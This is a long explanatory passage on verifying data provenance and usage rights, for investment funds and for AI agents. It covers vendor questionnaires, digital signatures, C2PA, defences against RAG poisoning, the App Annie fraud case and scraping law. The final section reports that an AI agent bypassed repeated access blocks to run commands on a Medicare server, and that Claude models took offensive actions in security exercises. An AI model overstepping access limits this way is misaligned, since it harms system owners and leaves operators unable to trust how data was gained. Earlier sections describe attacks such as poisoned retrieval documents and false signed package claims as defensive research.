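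The vendor first ticks its collection methods on a list of nine, including web scraping, phone apps, satellites, surveys and purchases from aggregators. If it buys data, it names the providers of the underlying information and describes how it checked that they had the legal right to supply it. It also supplies the relevant contracts, with confidential parts redacted, to show that it may resell the data or build new products from it. Finally, it lists anything upstream that could interrupt the supply, such as a licence about to expire or a website about to change its terms.

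Some questions are about the vendor's motives. The vendor has to disclose whether it invests using its own data or lets its employees do so, whether it tracks how the data would have performed against the stock market, and whether all customers receive the data at the same time. A vendor that trades on its own data could profit by delivering it late or distorting the numbers, so a buyer would want to know this even if the collection method is sound.

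The legal history covers the past five years of cease-and-desist orders, lawsuits, subpoenas and investigations related to the data practices of the vendor and, as far as the vendor is aware, its suppliers.

Vendors that scrape websites fill in an appendix. They disclose whether they collect pages that a site's robots.txt file lists as off limits to automated visitors, whether they hide behind proxies, and whether they collect from sites that require a password, a ticked box or a CAPTCHA. Their answers must also cover any contractors who scrape for them.

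The 2024 version has another appendix, on generative AI. There, the vendor lists its tools, describes what they do, and states whether it enters personal or confidential information into them. It also explains what data the tools were trained on and whether it reviews their output for accuracy and bias. These answers matter for provenance because a model can itself become a source of data. For example, if a vendor uses a language model to guess the shop behind an unclear card transaction, some of the shop names come from the model rather than the bank.

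Finally, the vendor names at least two people who have reviewed the answers. If the vendor has a legal or compliance department, one of the reviewers should work there.

### Which answers a buyer can check

The instructions only require answers that the vendor believes to be true "after performing a reasonable investigation", so an honest vendor can give a wrong answer, especially about a supplier's supplier. A buyer can check parts of some answers against outside evidence, but can rarely check a whole answer this way.

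| Topic | What the buyer can check | What rests on the vendor's word |
|---|---|---|
| Collection method | Whether the method could have produced this data | Whether the vendor also used other methods |
| Upstream contracts and resale rights | The redacted contracts, and a call to the supplier | The blacked-out terms, and any contracts left out |
| Staff trading | The written policy | Whether employees follow it |
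| Legal history | Lawsuits in public court records | Confidential investigations and private legal threats |
| Scraping | Each website's terms and robots.txt file | Which pages the scrapers visited and how they identified themselves |
| Generative AI | The public terms of the tools named | Where the vendor uses them, and whether anyone reviews the output |
| Named reviewers | Whether they exist and hold those jobs | How carefully they checked |

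A buyer can check some of a vendor's answers against the data. If a dataset includes prices that appear only on pages a website has closed to scrapers, a vendor that denies scraping those pages needs to explain how it got the prices. If the data comes from a phone app, the buyer can install the app and read the notices it shows users about their data.

Buyers mostly cannot see the vendor conduct that would worry them most, such as misuse of confidential records inside the company. Customers of the app-data company App Annie, for example, relied on assurances about its data that turned out to be false. A questionnaire may lead a careless vendor to discover a missing contract, but a dishonest vendor can still answer falsely. Written answers from named people at least make it harder to pass off a lie later as a misunderstanding.

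### When the source is a person

In May 2026 FISD published a separate form for expert networks, which are firms that connect investors with people who know an industry. The *Expert Network Research Provider Due Diligence Questionnaire* is mostly about whether those people are who they claim to be. It covers identity and employment checks, references, and how the network investigates experts who misrepresent themselves. For example, a network must explain how it verifies that someone who claims to be a company's customer really is one. It must also give the share of applicants it rejects, and a share near zero probably means it isn't checking much.

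The investor sometimes can't repeat these checks. In a "double-blind" call, neither the expert nor the investor knows who the other is beforehand or during the call, so the investor depends entirely on the expert network.

Many investors read transcripts instead of making calls, which creates more chances for the expert's words to be changed. The form covers who (or what software) prepares the transcripts, whether anyone edits them, and whether the expert can approve the result. An agent searching a transcript library may see a confident statement from a "former customer", but not whether anyone confirmed that the person was a customer or whether the transcript is accurate. Anonymous product reviews pose much the same problem, but a transcript library has an owner who can answer questions.

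### Hashes, signatures and signed histories

Software can check authenticity and integrity without a questionnaire if the source has prepared for it. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, and changing one digit in the file produces a very different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

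A hash is not enough by itself, because someone who replaces the file on a website can usually replace the published hash too. A digital signature solves this. The source keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To send a document d, it does two things:

1. Compute the hash, h = H(d).
2. Compute a signature, σ = Sign(private key, h, source name, time).

The recipient hashes the document it received to get h′, then runs Verify(public key, h′, source name, time, σ). The check passes only if h′ equals the signed hash h and the signature σ came from the matching private key. A certificate from an authority the recipient already trusts links the public key to a named organisation. The result is an attestation, a signed statement about data that a recipient can verify by computation.

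Suppose a box supplier signs a price list that gives £0.60 per box. If somebody changes the price to £0.16 in transit, the hash no longer matches and the signature check fails. But the check would still pass if the supplier had typed £0.16 by mistake before signing.

While one signature covers one version of a file, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for recording a file's history across several versions, in what are called "Content Credentials". Its steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, the software that makes or edits a file attaches a manifest containing a hash of the content, a signature, and facts such as the tool, the edits and any use of AI. When somebody edits the file in another compatible program, that program can add a new manifest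 that refers to the earlier one, which creates a chain of signed edits.

The signature on the manifest identifies the tool that produced the file, so an Adobe signature doesn't mean that Adobe vouches for the picture. A publisher that wants to vouch for the content itself adds a second signature, using a separate certificate that costs from hundreds to a few thousand dollars a year.

Chains of provenance records break easily. Many websites strip metadata from images to make them smaller. LinkedIn displays an icon for an image's credentials but removes the credentials from the copy it shows. A missing credential is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Invisible watermarks can help recover a lost record, but they sometimes match the wrong file or none at all.

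News publishers may also break the chain on purpose. A photographer's location and the exact time of a picture can put people in danger, so IPTC recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher replaces all earlier credentials with its own signature. This protects sources, but the reader, like the aggregator's customer, then sees only the respected name at the end of the chain.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a more general format called PROV. It describes history in terms of entities (such as files or records), the activities that use or produce them, and the agents (people or programs) responsible. It can describe a table of card transactions as easily as a photograph. *Ask the Curator* (2026) demonstrates PROV in HERITRACE, an editing tool for catalogue records. In the demonstration, a curator mistakenly merges the records of two different publications, even though the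 screen shows that they conflict. HERITRACE stores the time, the person responsible and the source for every change, so the curator can work out what happened and undo the merge. The curator also has to correct the identifier, because both records still point to the same one and would otherwise look like duplicates.

PROV doesn't require signatures, so whoever controls the records could rewrite the history as well. One remedy is a shared log that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026) describes an internet standard called SCITT, in which an institution submits signed statements to such a log and gets a receipt for each. This makes it much harder for a vendor to give two customers different signed versions of the "same" dataset, or to later deny what it published.

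### How many sources sign their data

Very few news photographs carry credentials. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) samples images from major news sites every month. On 1 November 2026 it covered 477 publishers in 122 countries and found C2PA data in about 40 of 7,350 images (0.54%).

In the more detailed July results, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports credentials on 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%). The signing certificates belonged to OpenAI, Adobe, Canva and IPTC itself, whose own site was in the sample. None belonged to a newspaper or broadcaster, although the crawl didn't examine the separate publisher signatures. The credentials therefore mostly identified the software used to produce an image, not a news organisation that vouched for it. Two of the 15 images failed validation. One had an expired certificate, and the other had changed after signing, which typically happens when a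 delivery network compresses an image. An agent that treated every failed check as an attack would probably have raised two false alarms among these 15 images.

Broadcasters may be further ahead. France Télévisions signs its daily news programmes. IPTC reports that at an October 2026 meeting in Tokyo, Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism, and a Japanese broadcaster said it had used C2PA in production for a year. C2PA now also covers plain text, which is most of what an agent reads, but nobody seems to have measured how many web pages use it.

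No comparable figures exist for data feeds, and agents' connectors offer little support for signed data. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, points out that neither the connector standard MCP nor Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, has a standard field for a proof about data. Both can help establish who is at the other end of a connection, so an agent can confirm that it has reached a vendor's server. But if the agent later passes a number from that server to another agent, no standard proof of origin goes with the number.

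Partial adoption may protect an agent less than it seems. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, proposes checking signatures before documents enter the store that a government agency's AI searches. The paper changed greatly between versions. An early one, subtitled *Provenance-Verified Defense-in-Depth*, gives this limit on an attacker who has no valid key:

attack success ≤ (1 − p) × attack success without the defence

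Here p is the share of documents in the store that have valid signatures. The guarantee implies that if 90% of them do, the attacker's success rate should fall by at least nine-tenths, which looks too optimistic because five planted texts were usually enough in the PoisonedRAG experiment. An attacker who can still add five unsigned texts loses little when everybody else starts signing. The guarantee is convincing only when p = 1 and the store accepts nothing unsigned. An agent that enforced this rule on the open web would have almost nothing to read, but a tax agency could enforce it for its own regulations.

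### False documents with valid signatures

A store that accepts only signed documents is still open to anyone who holds a valid key. The early version of *RAGShield* tested signature checks using simulated signatures. The checks alone blocked every document planted by outsiders, including those with forged signatures. Insiders with a valid key succeeded 8% of the time, and insiders who had also adapted their documents to the defence succeeded 11% of the time. Both rates were the same as with no defence.

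A later version, subtitled *Detecting Numerical Claim Manipulation*, turns this into a formal result called Provenance Insufficiency. According to this proposition, provenance checks alone cannot stop an insider who changes a number. The reason is that the check depends on the hash, the signature and the key, and never on whether the contents are true. Write V(d) = 1 if document d passes. An insider can sign anything, so for a true document d and a false one d*:

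V(d) = V(d*) = 1

If a tax agency employee changes a deduction from $15,000 to $15,500 before signing the page, a longer key or a better hash function won't help, because the cryptography is working as intended. Only a check on the content can catch the change, and Patil adds one that compares numbers across documents.

This is a strong objection to treating a signature as proof of truth, but a weaker one to signing. Signatures cut the number of possible attackers from everyone on the internet to the people with access to a key. They also help to identify the culprit. The early version combines the two benefits in a formula:

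P(defence) = D + (1 − D) × F

D is the chance that a content check catches the false document, and F is the chance that the signed records later identify who was responsible. If D is 60% and F is 50%, the chance of catching the document or tracing who was responsible is 80%. But the extra 20 percentage points are cases where the agent has already used the false number. Knowing who was responsible may allow a fund with a contract and lawyers to recover its losses, but may not help a small manufacturer that has paid a fraudulent supplier.

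Other kinds of proof have a similar gap. Gopalakrishna built a system in which one agent proves a fact about a number without revealing the number, for example that a client's order is below a limit. The proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check, but it covers only the number the agent entered. If the order is for £90,000 and the agent enters £9,000, the proof will correctly show that £9,000 is under a £10,000 limit. Gopalakrishna proposes adding a second proof, from protected hardware, that a specific program read the number from the official record. He has tested this only with a mock hardware authority, and it would still not establish whether the official record was right.

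A publisher can sign a false claim with its own key, so the attack doesn't require a rogue employee or a stolen key. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested coding agents that choose between two software packages. The publisher of one package added a false sentence to its own description, saying its rival was no longer actively developed. In one example, the agent picked the package with the false claim even though the rival had a more recent release and 69 times as many downloads. The attack worked in all 72 test cases. When the description had a valid signature, the attack worked in 69 cases, and in half of the replies the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

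People may infer from a provenance label that content is accurate. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues ran an online experiment with about 6,000 people and found that provenance labels increased trust in digital news platforms (*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*). IPTC warns that Content Credentials don't indicate whether content is accurate.

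Louck and colleagues propose a different use for the publisher's identity. A publisher has what they call standing to describe its own product, but not to announce that a competitor's product is dead. Software can check standing by comparing the claim's subject with the publisher's identity, without knowing whether the claim is true. When the check was used to decide which descriptions to edit, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices.

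The same idea could help the box-buying agent, which might discount a supplier's statement that a rival has stopped delivering. But it doesn't catch a supplier that lies about itself, and it needs a catalogue that records who published each entry, which much of the web lacks.

### Whether agents act on provenance

Provenance protects an agent only if the system handles data from doubtful sources differently. The simplest approach is to label each item with its source and let the model decide how to treat it.

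*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a statement's source label affects what an agent does, using five open-weight models and 450 tasks. In each task, the agent chose its next action from a mix of evidence. The researchers added one statement and varied only whether it was labelled as a trusted current record or an untrusted outside source. Changing the label altered the agent's choice in 1.7% of cases when the statement supported the right action, and in 5.4% when it pointed to a wrong one, such as cancelling an order that the customer wanted to exchange.

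Those percentages are small partly because the models usually chose correctly under either label. The error rates are more informative:

| Evidence given to the agent | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| No added statement | 6.7% |
| Misleading statement labelled as trusted | 12.2% |
| The same statement labelled as untrusted | 9.5% |

An agent that fully respected the label would have stayed at 6.7% in the last row. The label removed about half of the harm.

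In these runs the models also had a written rule about which sources they could rely on. The rule helped on average, since without it the misleading untrusted statement led to wrong choices 14.9% of the time. The benefit varied a lot between models. Mistral's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek's rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The rule also reduced errors from statements labelled as trusted, and changing the label affected choices about as often with the rule as without it. The rule seems to have made the models more accurate in general without making them much better at telling sources apart.

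Current evidence can hide an agent's reliance on old data. In one task, a customer authorised two bags for a flight, while an old note recorded a preference for four. The agent booked two. When Liao and colleagues removed the customer's current request, it booked four, and when they also removed the old note, it booked two again. An operator who tested only the complete version would have concluded that the agent ignored old notes.

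Liao and colleagues designed the tasks to mix good and bad evidence, so the error rates don't predict how often agents fail in ordinary use. Most of the models are also small by current standards, and stronger ones may follow labels better. Still, clear labels can fail even when nobody is trying to mislead the agent. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), users asked for the ID of a scan, but the tool returned only a document's ID, tagged as a document ID. Only 7 of 120 answers said that the output contained no scan ID. Clearer wording sharply reduced other mistakes, such as presenting incomplete results as complete, but agents still got the ID's origin wrong 94% of the time.

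An operator can also check the agent's answer after it is written. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that combine several tools. Suppose a medical agent writes that, according to a patient's chart, a drug reduced deaths. The claim may be correct, but it came from a clinical trial, not the chart. A checker that pools all the evidence would approve the claim because the trial supports it. ProvenanceGuard splits the answer into single claims, finds the source most likely to support each one, tests whether it does, and compares that source with the one the agent named.

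On 361 claims, the system blocked 99.3% of those it should have blocked, but about a third of the claims it blocked were fine. It identified the right source 85.8% of the time. In a harder test with many similar sources, it got both the source and its relation to the claim right only 22.9% of the time. Ten suppliers' pages about cardboard boxes would probably be closer to the harder test. Blocking also reduces what the agent can deliver. An automatic repair step resolved all 173 blocked answers, but in 144 cases it gave a cautious reply instead of correcting the text.

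Alvarez and colleagues tested whether a checker can catch false attributions, and it caught all 50 that they deliberately inserted. They did not test whether agents give less weight to weak sources. Their collection of real agent runs also provides little evidence of how common false attributions are, because those runs rarely combined different kinds of source.

### What an operator can ask once

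The case for applying the funds' approach to agents can be set out in five premises:

1. Some facts about provenance belong to the source and change slowly, such as who runs it, how it collects data and whom it buys from.
2. An operator can ask for these facts once, store the answers, and let software look them up whenever the agent uses the source.
3. The stored answers apply to a document only if software can confirm that the document came from that source and that nobody has changed it since.
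4. Even an authentic document can repeat a claim from elsewhere, or make a claim that its publisher has no standing to make.
5. Models don't reliably act on source labels, so ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the consequences.

If these hold, a questionnaire can protect an agent that repeatedly uses the same identifiable sources, as long as other checks run on every document.

| Question | When to ask it | Where the answer comes from |
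|---|---|---|
| Who runs the source, and how does it collect data? | Once per source | Questionnaire |
| Whom does it buy from, and on what terms? | Once per source | Questionnaire and contracts |
| Which keys or web addresses does it use? | Once per source | The source, through a separate channel |
| Did it send this document? | Every document | Signature or secure connection |
| Has anybody changed the document? | Every document | Hash and signature |
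| Did the source establish this claim or repeat it? | Every document | Links to the original, if there are any |
| Is the publisher making a claim about a competitor? | Every document | Comparison of the publisher with the claim's subject |

This approach makes economic sense for sources that agents use regularly. If a review costs £2,000 in staff time and agents use the source 10,000 times before the next review, the cost is 20p per use.

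The second premise is probably the weakest, because a vendor can start using generative AI or change suppliers a week after it answers. Every stored answer should therefore have an expiry date, and the contract could require the vendor to report changes. The third premise is easier to satisfy than the low use of signatures suggests, because an ordinary secure web connection already confirms which web address a page came from. That is enough for a supplier's own site if the operator has confirmed the address. It doesn't help much with a forum, where the address identifies the site's owner and not the person who wrote the post.

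Nobody will answer questions about a forum post, an anonymous review or an abandoned website. The early version of *RAGShield* proposes graded trust levels for documents without a full signature. Trust is capped at 0.5 if the system has confirmed only the web address, 0.6 if it has also stored a hash, and 0.8 if several official sources agree. Patil hadn't built this scheme, and the numbers are based on judgement rather than measurement. A single score can also mislead, because a stored hash can show that a page hasn't changed but doesn't make its author more reliable.

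A simpler rule is to let the agent investigate a claim from a source nobody is accountable for, but not act on that source alone. If the agent reads that a factory has flooded, it can query the supplier's stock system or ask the manager to phone before it orders. If it finds a price forecast on an aggregator's site, it can look for the original and treat the forecast as anonymous if there isn't one. The operator should build this limit into the software that places orders, because telling the model to be careful with forum posts may only partly work.

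The "unknown" label also has to stay with the claim when the agent saves it. Otherwise the forum post will later appear among the agent's own notes, next to results from tools the operator trusts. Maxwell built a guard that includes this kind of memory control. In a test on 60 live agent runs, it caught 96% of the hazards but also raised false alarms in 38% of the harmless cases, which somebody would have to deal with.

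## Establishing the right to use data

Once a fund knows where a dataset came from, its lawyers can check whether everyone who handled it had the right to pass it on.

### Legal grounds for rejecting data

Material non-public information (MNPI) probably worries funds most, although trading on it isn't always illegal in the United States. According to Akin Gump's *SEC Division of Examinations (Finally) Speaks on Alternative Data* (2022), a law firm's analysis, an insider trading case also requires proof of deception or a breached legal duty, and of the required state of mind. For example, a fund might pay people to stand on a public street and count the customers entering a chain's shops. The count could move the share price, but nobody has deceived anyone or breached a duty, so the fund can generally trade on it. If the chain's finance manager secretly sells the fund the same numbers from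 the tills, the manager has breached a duty to the employer, and trading on them is probably illegal.

Funds often reject data on suspicion alone, because receiving material nonpublic information (MNPI) is expensive even if nobody trades on it. A fund without good access controls may have to restrict trading across the whole firm, according to a Bloomberg Law article by two Lowenstein Sandler lawyers and a data scientist who has worked at large quant funds.

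Someone outside the company that the data describes can also commit a breach of confidence. A courier knows how many parcels a retailer ships, but its contract may let it use that information only to deliver them. If the courier sells the counts anyway, any fund that buys them is relying on data sold in breach of that contract.

When a collector obtains data by deception, the person who supplies it agrees to hand it over, but on a false understanding. The collector might pose as a customer to get a price list, or offer a free app that claims to protect privacy and then sell its users' browsing history.

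People may never have agreed to the sale of their personal data. Lowenstein Sandler lists the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and China's data security law among the rules a vendor may have to meet. Deleting names doesn't always solve the problem, because the addresses where a phone is located at night and during the day can identify its owner.

Finally, many websites' terms forbid automated collection. A vendor that ignores these terms is more likely to face a contract claim than a criminal charge, but the website can also block the vendor, which would cut off the fund's data feed.

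### Permission at every link

Card data might pass from a cardholder to a budgeting app, then to an aggregator, a vendor and a fund. Each of them can pass on only the rights it received. If P₁ is the set of uses that the cardholder allows, P₂ the set that the app allows, and so on, then:

uses open to the fund ⊆ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

The fund may use the data in a given way only if every link allows it. If the cardholders agreed to let the app share spending totals but not individual records, the fund may not use individual records, even if the vendor's licence allows it. The formula applies to data that somebody controls through consent, contract or confidence, and not to counts of people on a public street, which anyone may make without permission.

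Small doubts compound along the chain. If each of the four transfers independently has a 95% chance of being properly authorised, the chance that all four are is only about 81%.

The first owner of the data can make the chain of permissions easier to check. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Davis Polk Discusses SEC Enforcement Action Against Alternative Data Provider*, the law firm Davis Polk advises companies that supply data to state in their contracts whether anyone may use it for trading. The firm was commenting on the case of App Annie, a vendor that used data in ways the companies supplying it had not agreed to.

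### What App Annie promised and what it did

App Annie sold estimates of mobile apps' downloads, usage and revenue. The account below comes from *In the Matter of App Annie Inc. and Bertrand Schmitt* (2021), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). App Annie and Schmitt, its co-founder and chief executive, neither admitted nor denied the findings.

App Annie's free product, Connect, let app companies track their own apps. To use it, they gave App Annie their app store logins, which let it collect their confidential figures. App Annie promised in its terms of service to use these figures only in "aggregated pools of information", so that nobody could identify any one company's data. Its paid product, Intelligence, contained the estimates. More than 100 trading firms subscribed, and Schmitt had App Annie charge them more than other customers because he understood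 how valuable the estimates were to them.

From late 2014 to mid-2018, App Annie used individual companies' confidential figures to correct its estimates before selling them. At first, a group of engineers in Beijing called the Delivery Team did this by hand. They concentrated on the apps that mattered most to the highest-paying subscribers. When a subscriber complained that an estimate was wrong, they looked up the real figure and moved the estimate towards it. They kept no record of which estimates they changed. Some colleagues knew there was a "QA" (quality assurance) step, but not what it involved.

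By 2016 more subscribers were complaining about accuracy and leaving for competitors. The chief data scientist proposed rebuilding the statistical model. Schmitt rejected this as slow and expensive for a modest improvement, and in October 2016 he approved an automatic method called "error-halving". If E is the model's estimate and A is the real figure, the rule was:

if E differs from A by more than a set percentage, publish (E + A) / 2

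For example, if an app had 1,000,000 downloads and the model estimated 640,000, App Annie would publish 820,000. This reduces the error from 36% to 18%, within the 20% margin that App Annie said it achieved for 80% to 90% of its estimates for top-ranked apps. The chief data scientist refused to help because the method had no basis in data science. The Delivery Team introduced the method gradually between March and June 2017 so that subscribers wouldn't notice.

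Meanwhile, App Annie was reassuring its customers, including in answers to their diligence questionnaires.

| What App Annie told trading firms | What the SEC found |
|---|---|
| A statistical model produced the estimates from aggregated, anonymised data | Staff altered the model's results using individual companies' figures |
| App companies had consented to this use of their data | They had consented only to aggregated, anonymised use |
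| The model did not use data from public companies | It used all their download and usage data, and some of their revenue data |
| The company regularly reviewed its compliance | It did no regular reviews |

Around late 2014, Schmitt had agreed to exclude some public companies' data, but nobody wrote the policy down until April 2017. Even then, it covered only revenue data from companies that earned more than 5% of their total revenue from apps. App Annie stopped the alterations and excluded all public company data in June 2018, after it learned of the SEC's investigation. Schmitt resigned as chief executive around the same time, and the company eventually built the new model its data scientist had proposed.

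App Annie paid a $10 million penalty. Schmitt paid $300,000 and accepted a three-year ban on serving as a director or officer of a public company. The SEC (2021) called the case its first enforcement action charging an alternative data provider with securities fraud.

The legal theory is open to dispute. App Annie didn't trade on the estimates, and the fraud rule the SEC applied covers deception "in connection with" buying or selling securities. The SEC reasoned that App Annie had encouraged its customers to trade on the estimates, and that they did. Davis Polk quotes SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, who thought this read the rule too broadly. App Annie settled, so no court decided the question.

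### Why an accuracy test would have favoured App Annie

The breach made the estimates more accurate. A fund that checked App Annie and an honest competitor against reported results, for instance in a backtest, would have tended to prefer App Annie, and halving the error would have strengthened that preference. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Reaches Settlement with App Annie* compares the company to a pupil who works backwards from the answers in the back of the textbook.

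Buyers' attention to accuracy also helped cause the breach, because the engineers altered the estimates that subscribers had complained about. Unusually accurate estimates are therefore a reason to ask how a vendor produced them, especially when it holds the real figures. A fund might have noticed that App Annie was much more accurate about apps whose owners used Connect than about other apps, but only if it knew which apps those were. Even then, a legitimate model could show a smaller gap of the same kind.

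### Section 204A and the SEC's risk alert

After the App Annie case, funds were unsure what the SEC expected of them as data buyers. Much of what it expects comes from Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act, which applies to the firms that manage funds. Debevoise's *The SEC’s New Risk Alert Warns about the Use of Alternative Data* (2022) quotes the section, which requires an adviser to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written procedures reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of MNPI. An adviser with poor procedures can therefore break this law even if it never receives any MNPI.

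In the April 2022 risk alert *Investment Adviser MNPI Compliance Issues*, the SEC's inspection staff said that failures under Section 204A and a related ethics rule were among the most common they found. Akin Gump quotes the passages on alternative data. Some advisers did "ad hoc and inconsistent diligence" on vendors, or had no procedure for dealing with red flags about a source. Others vetted a vendor when they first bought its data but had no system for deciding when the passage of time or a change in the vendor's collection methods called for another review. Some could not produce documents showing that they had followed their own procedures.

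Repeat reviews would have mattered with App Annie because error-halving began in 2017, presumably after many subscribers had finished their checks. A second questionnaire would probably have produced the same false answers, but it might have prompted a fund to ask for the written policy on public companies' data. App Annie had no such policy before April 2017, and the one it had after that date contradicted what it was telling customers.

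### Equal scrutiny or scrutiny by risk

The examiners criticised advisers for failing to apply their diligence process to every source of alternative data, so Akin Gump suggests that managers confirm they are vetting all their vendors. A fund also can't know that a vendor is low-risk until it has asked some questions.

The Bloomberg Law article argues against giving every vendor the same thorough review. It says the SEC's vague guidance lets the largest funds set the standard, because smaller funds feel they must match them. Small funds may then give up alternative data or buy only from well-known "safe" vendors, which would also shut out new vendors. Two of its authors advise funds, so they would naturally prefer lighter duties for their clients, but their concern is valid. A dataset of rainfall readings is very unlikely to contain a company's secrets, and a month of legal work on it takes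 time away from reviewing riskier purchases.

The argument is weak on how a fund should recognise a risky vendor. App Annie was the leading seller of app data, so a fund that closely questioned only obscure vendors would have missed it. Better warning signs than obscurity are that a vendor holds confidential figures from the companies it estimates, and that customers pay it for estimates close to those figures.

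A fund can vet vendors consistently without reviewing them all in the same depth. It could ask every vendor the same short set of questions and use written criteria to decide which ones need a full review. This seems compatible with Section 204A, which requires advisers to take the nature of their business into account. FISD already offers a shorter compliance questionnaire for trial data and a guide to deciding which datasets count as alternative data.

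The SEC hasn't settled the argument. In October 2022 it proposed stricter checks on certain outside service providers, which might have included data vendors, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Lowenstein Sandler notes that state regulators could step in if the SEC becomes less active. New York's attorney general, for example, can prosecute securities fraud under the state's Martin Act.

### When an agent collects the data itself

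A fund can ask a vendor how it scrapes websites, but when an AI agent opens the pages itself, the agent's operator has to decide whether the collection is allowed.

In the United States, websites have often tried to stop unwanted automated visitors with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how courts have narrowed the law. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use information they are allowed to access for an improper purpose. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that scraping public pages isn't access "without authorization". But a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping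 and by using fake profiles, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Pages behind a login are riskier. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) discusses a Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Users had willingly given their passwords to another company, but the court held that Facebook could still revoke that company's access.

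Amazon relied on similar reasoning when it sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, but Comet was entering customers' accounts without identifying itself. In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to stop.

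The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user accesses Amazon's computers and the assistant is a tool. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling. In its view, users rather than Perplexity operate the tool. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet.

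The ruling is narrower than it may seem. The court left open the case of an agent that runs in a data centre and requests pages directly rather than through a user's browser. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, or whether a developer with more control over its agent would be responsible for it. The ruling also concerns only a temporary order, and the case continues.

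Websites can still enforce their terms as contracts, and Amazon has moved towards doing so. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that in September Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Amazon showed people a popup stating that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". It also amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Since the August ruling depended on how Comet works, a dispute about the facts could matter a lot.

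The popup's wording matters to anyone who uses an agent to shop, because if the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also be the one breaking its terms. A purchasing manager whose agent logs in to a supplier's ordering system could lose the company's account there, even if the agent's developer faces no claim.

An operator can reduce this risk by having its agent identify itself and by deciding once per website what the agent may do there. FISD's guidance on web collection is a reasonable list of topics for that decision. It covers terms of service, robots.txt files, request volume, copyright, privacy, and what to do after a cease-and-desist letter. Lawyers can't review every site that turns up in a search, so the operator also needs a default rule for unreviewed sites, such as letting the agent read public pages but not log in.

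### Licences for feeding purchased data to a model

Buying data doesn't automatically give the buyer permission to put it into an AI model. A licence written for human analysts might limit use to 20 named people and forbid disclosure to third parties. If the buyer's agent sends the data to a model on an AI company's servers, that may count as disclosure. It is also unclear whether the agent counts as one of the 20 users, or whether an employee who isn't one of them may read a summary the agent writes.

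A buyer needs to check its rights separately for each way an agent might use the data. Reading a price benchmark once to answer a question is a limited use. Training a model on the whole database is a much larger one, because the buyer may be unable to remove the data afterwards. Storing notes falls between the two. If the licence requires the buyer to delete the data when the subscription ends, the figures the agent copied into its memory must be deleted too, and the operator can find them only if each note records its source.

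A guide from FISD explains to vendors how investment firms use licensed data with AI and suggests ways to resolve common disagreements. Lowenstein Sandler advises funds to restrict vendors too, by making sure that a vendor doesn't use the funds' confidential information, such as trading positions, to build new datasets or train AI systems for others.

### Agents that crossed access restrictions

An agent can break access rules without its operator intending it to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from documents released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server through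 the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* adds that the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, it wrote to the Australian agency in charge, using an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later.

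An ordinary research task led to this break-in. If a fund's agent had done the same, the fund might have received non-public figures on drug spending that could move a pharmaceutical company's shares. The fund's vendor checks wouldn't have caught this because no vendor was involved, and a portfolio manager reading the summary might not have known how the agent got the numbers.

Anthropic's models have also caused incidents during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* calls Claude's actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept trying to solve the exercises, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to hide evidence of their actions. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary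 use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

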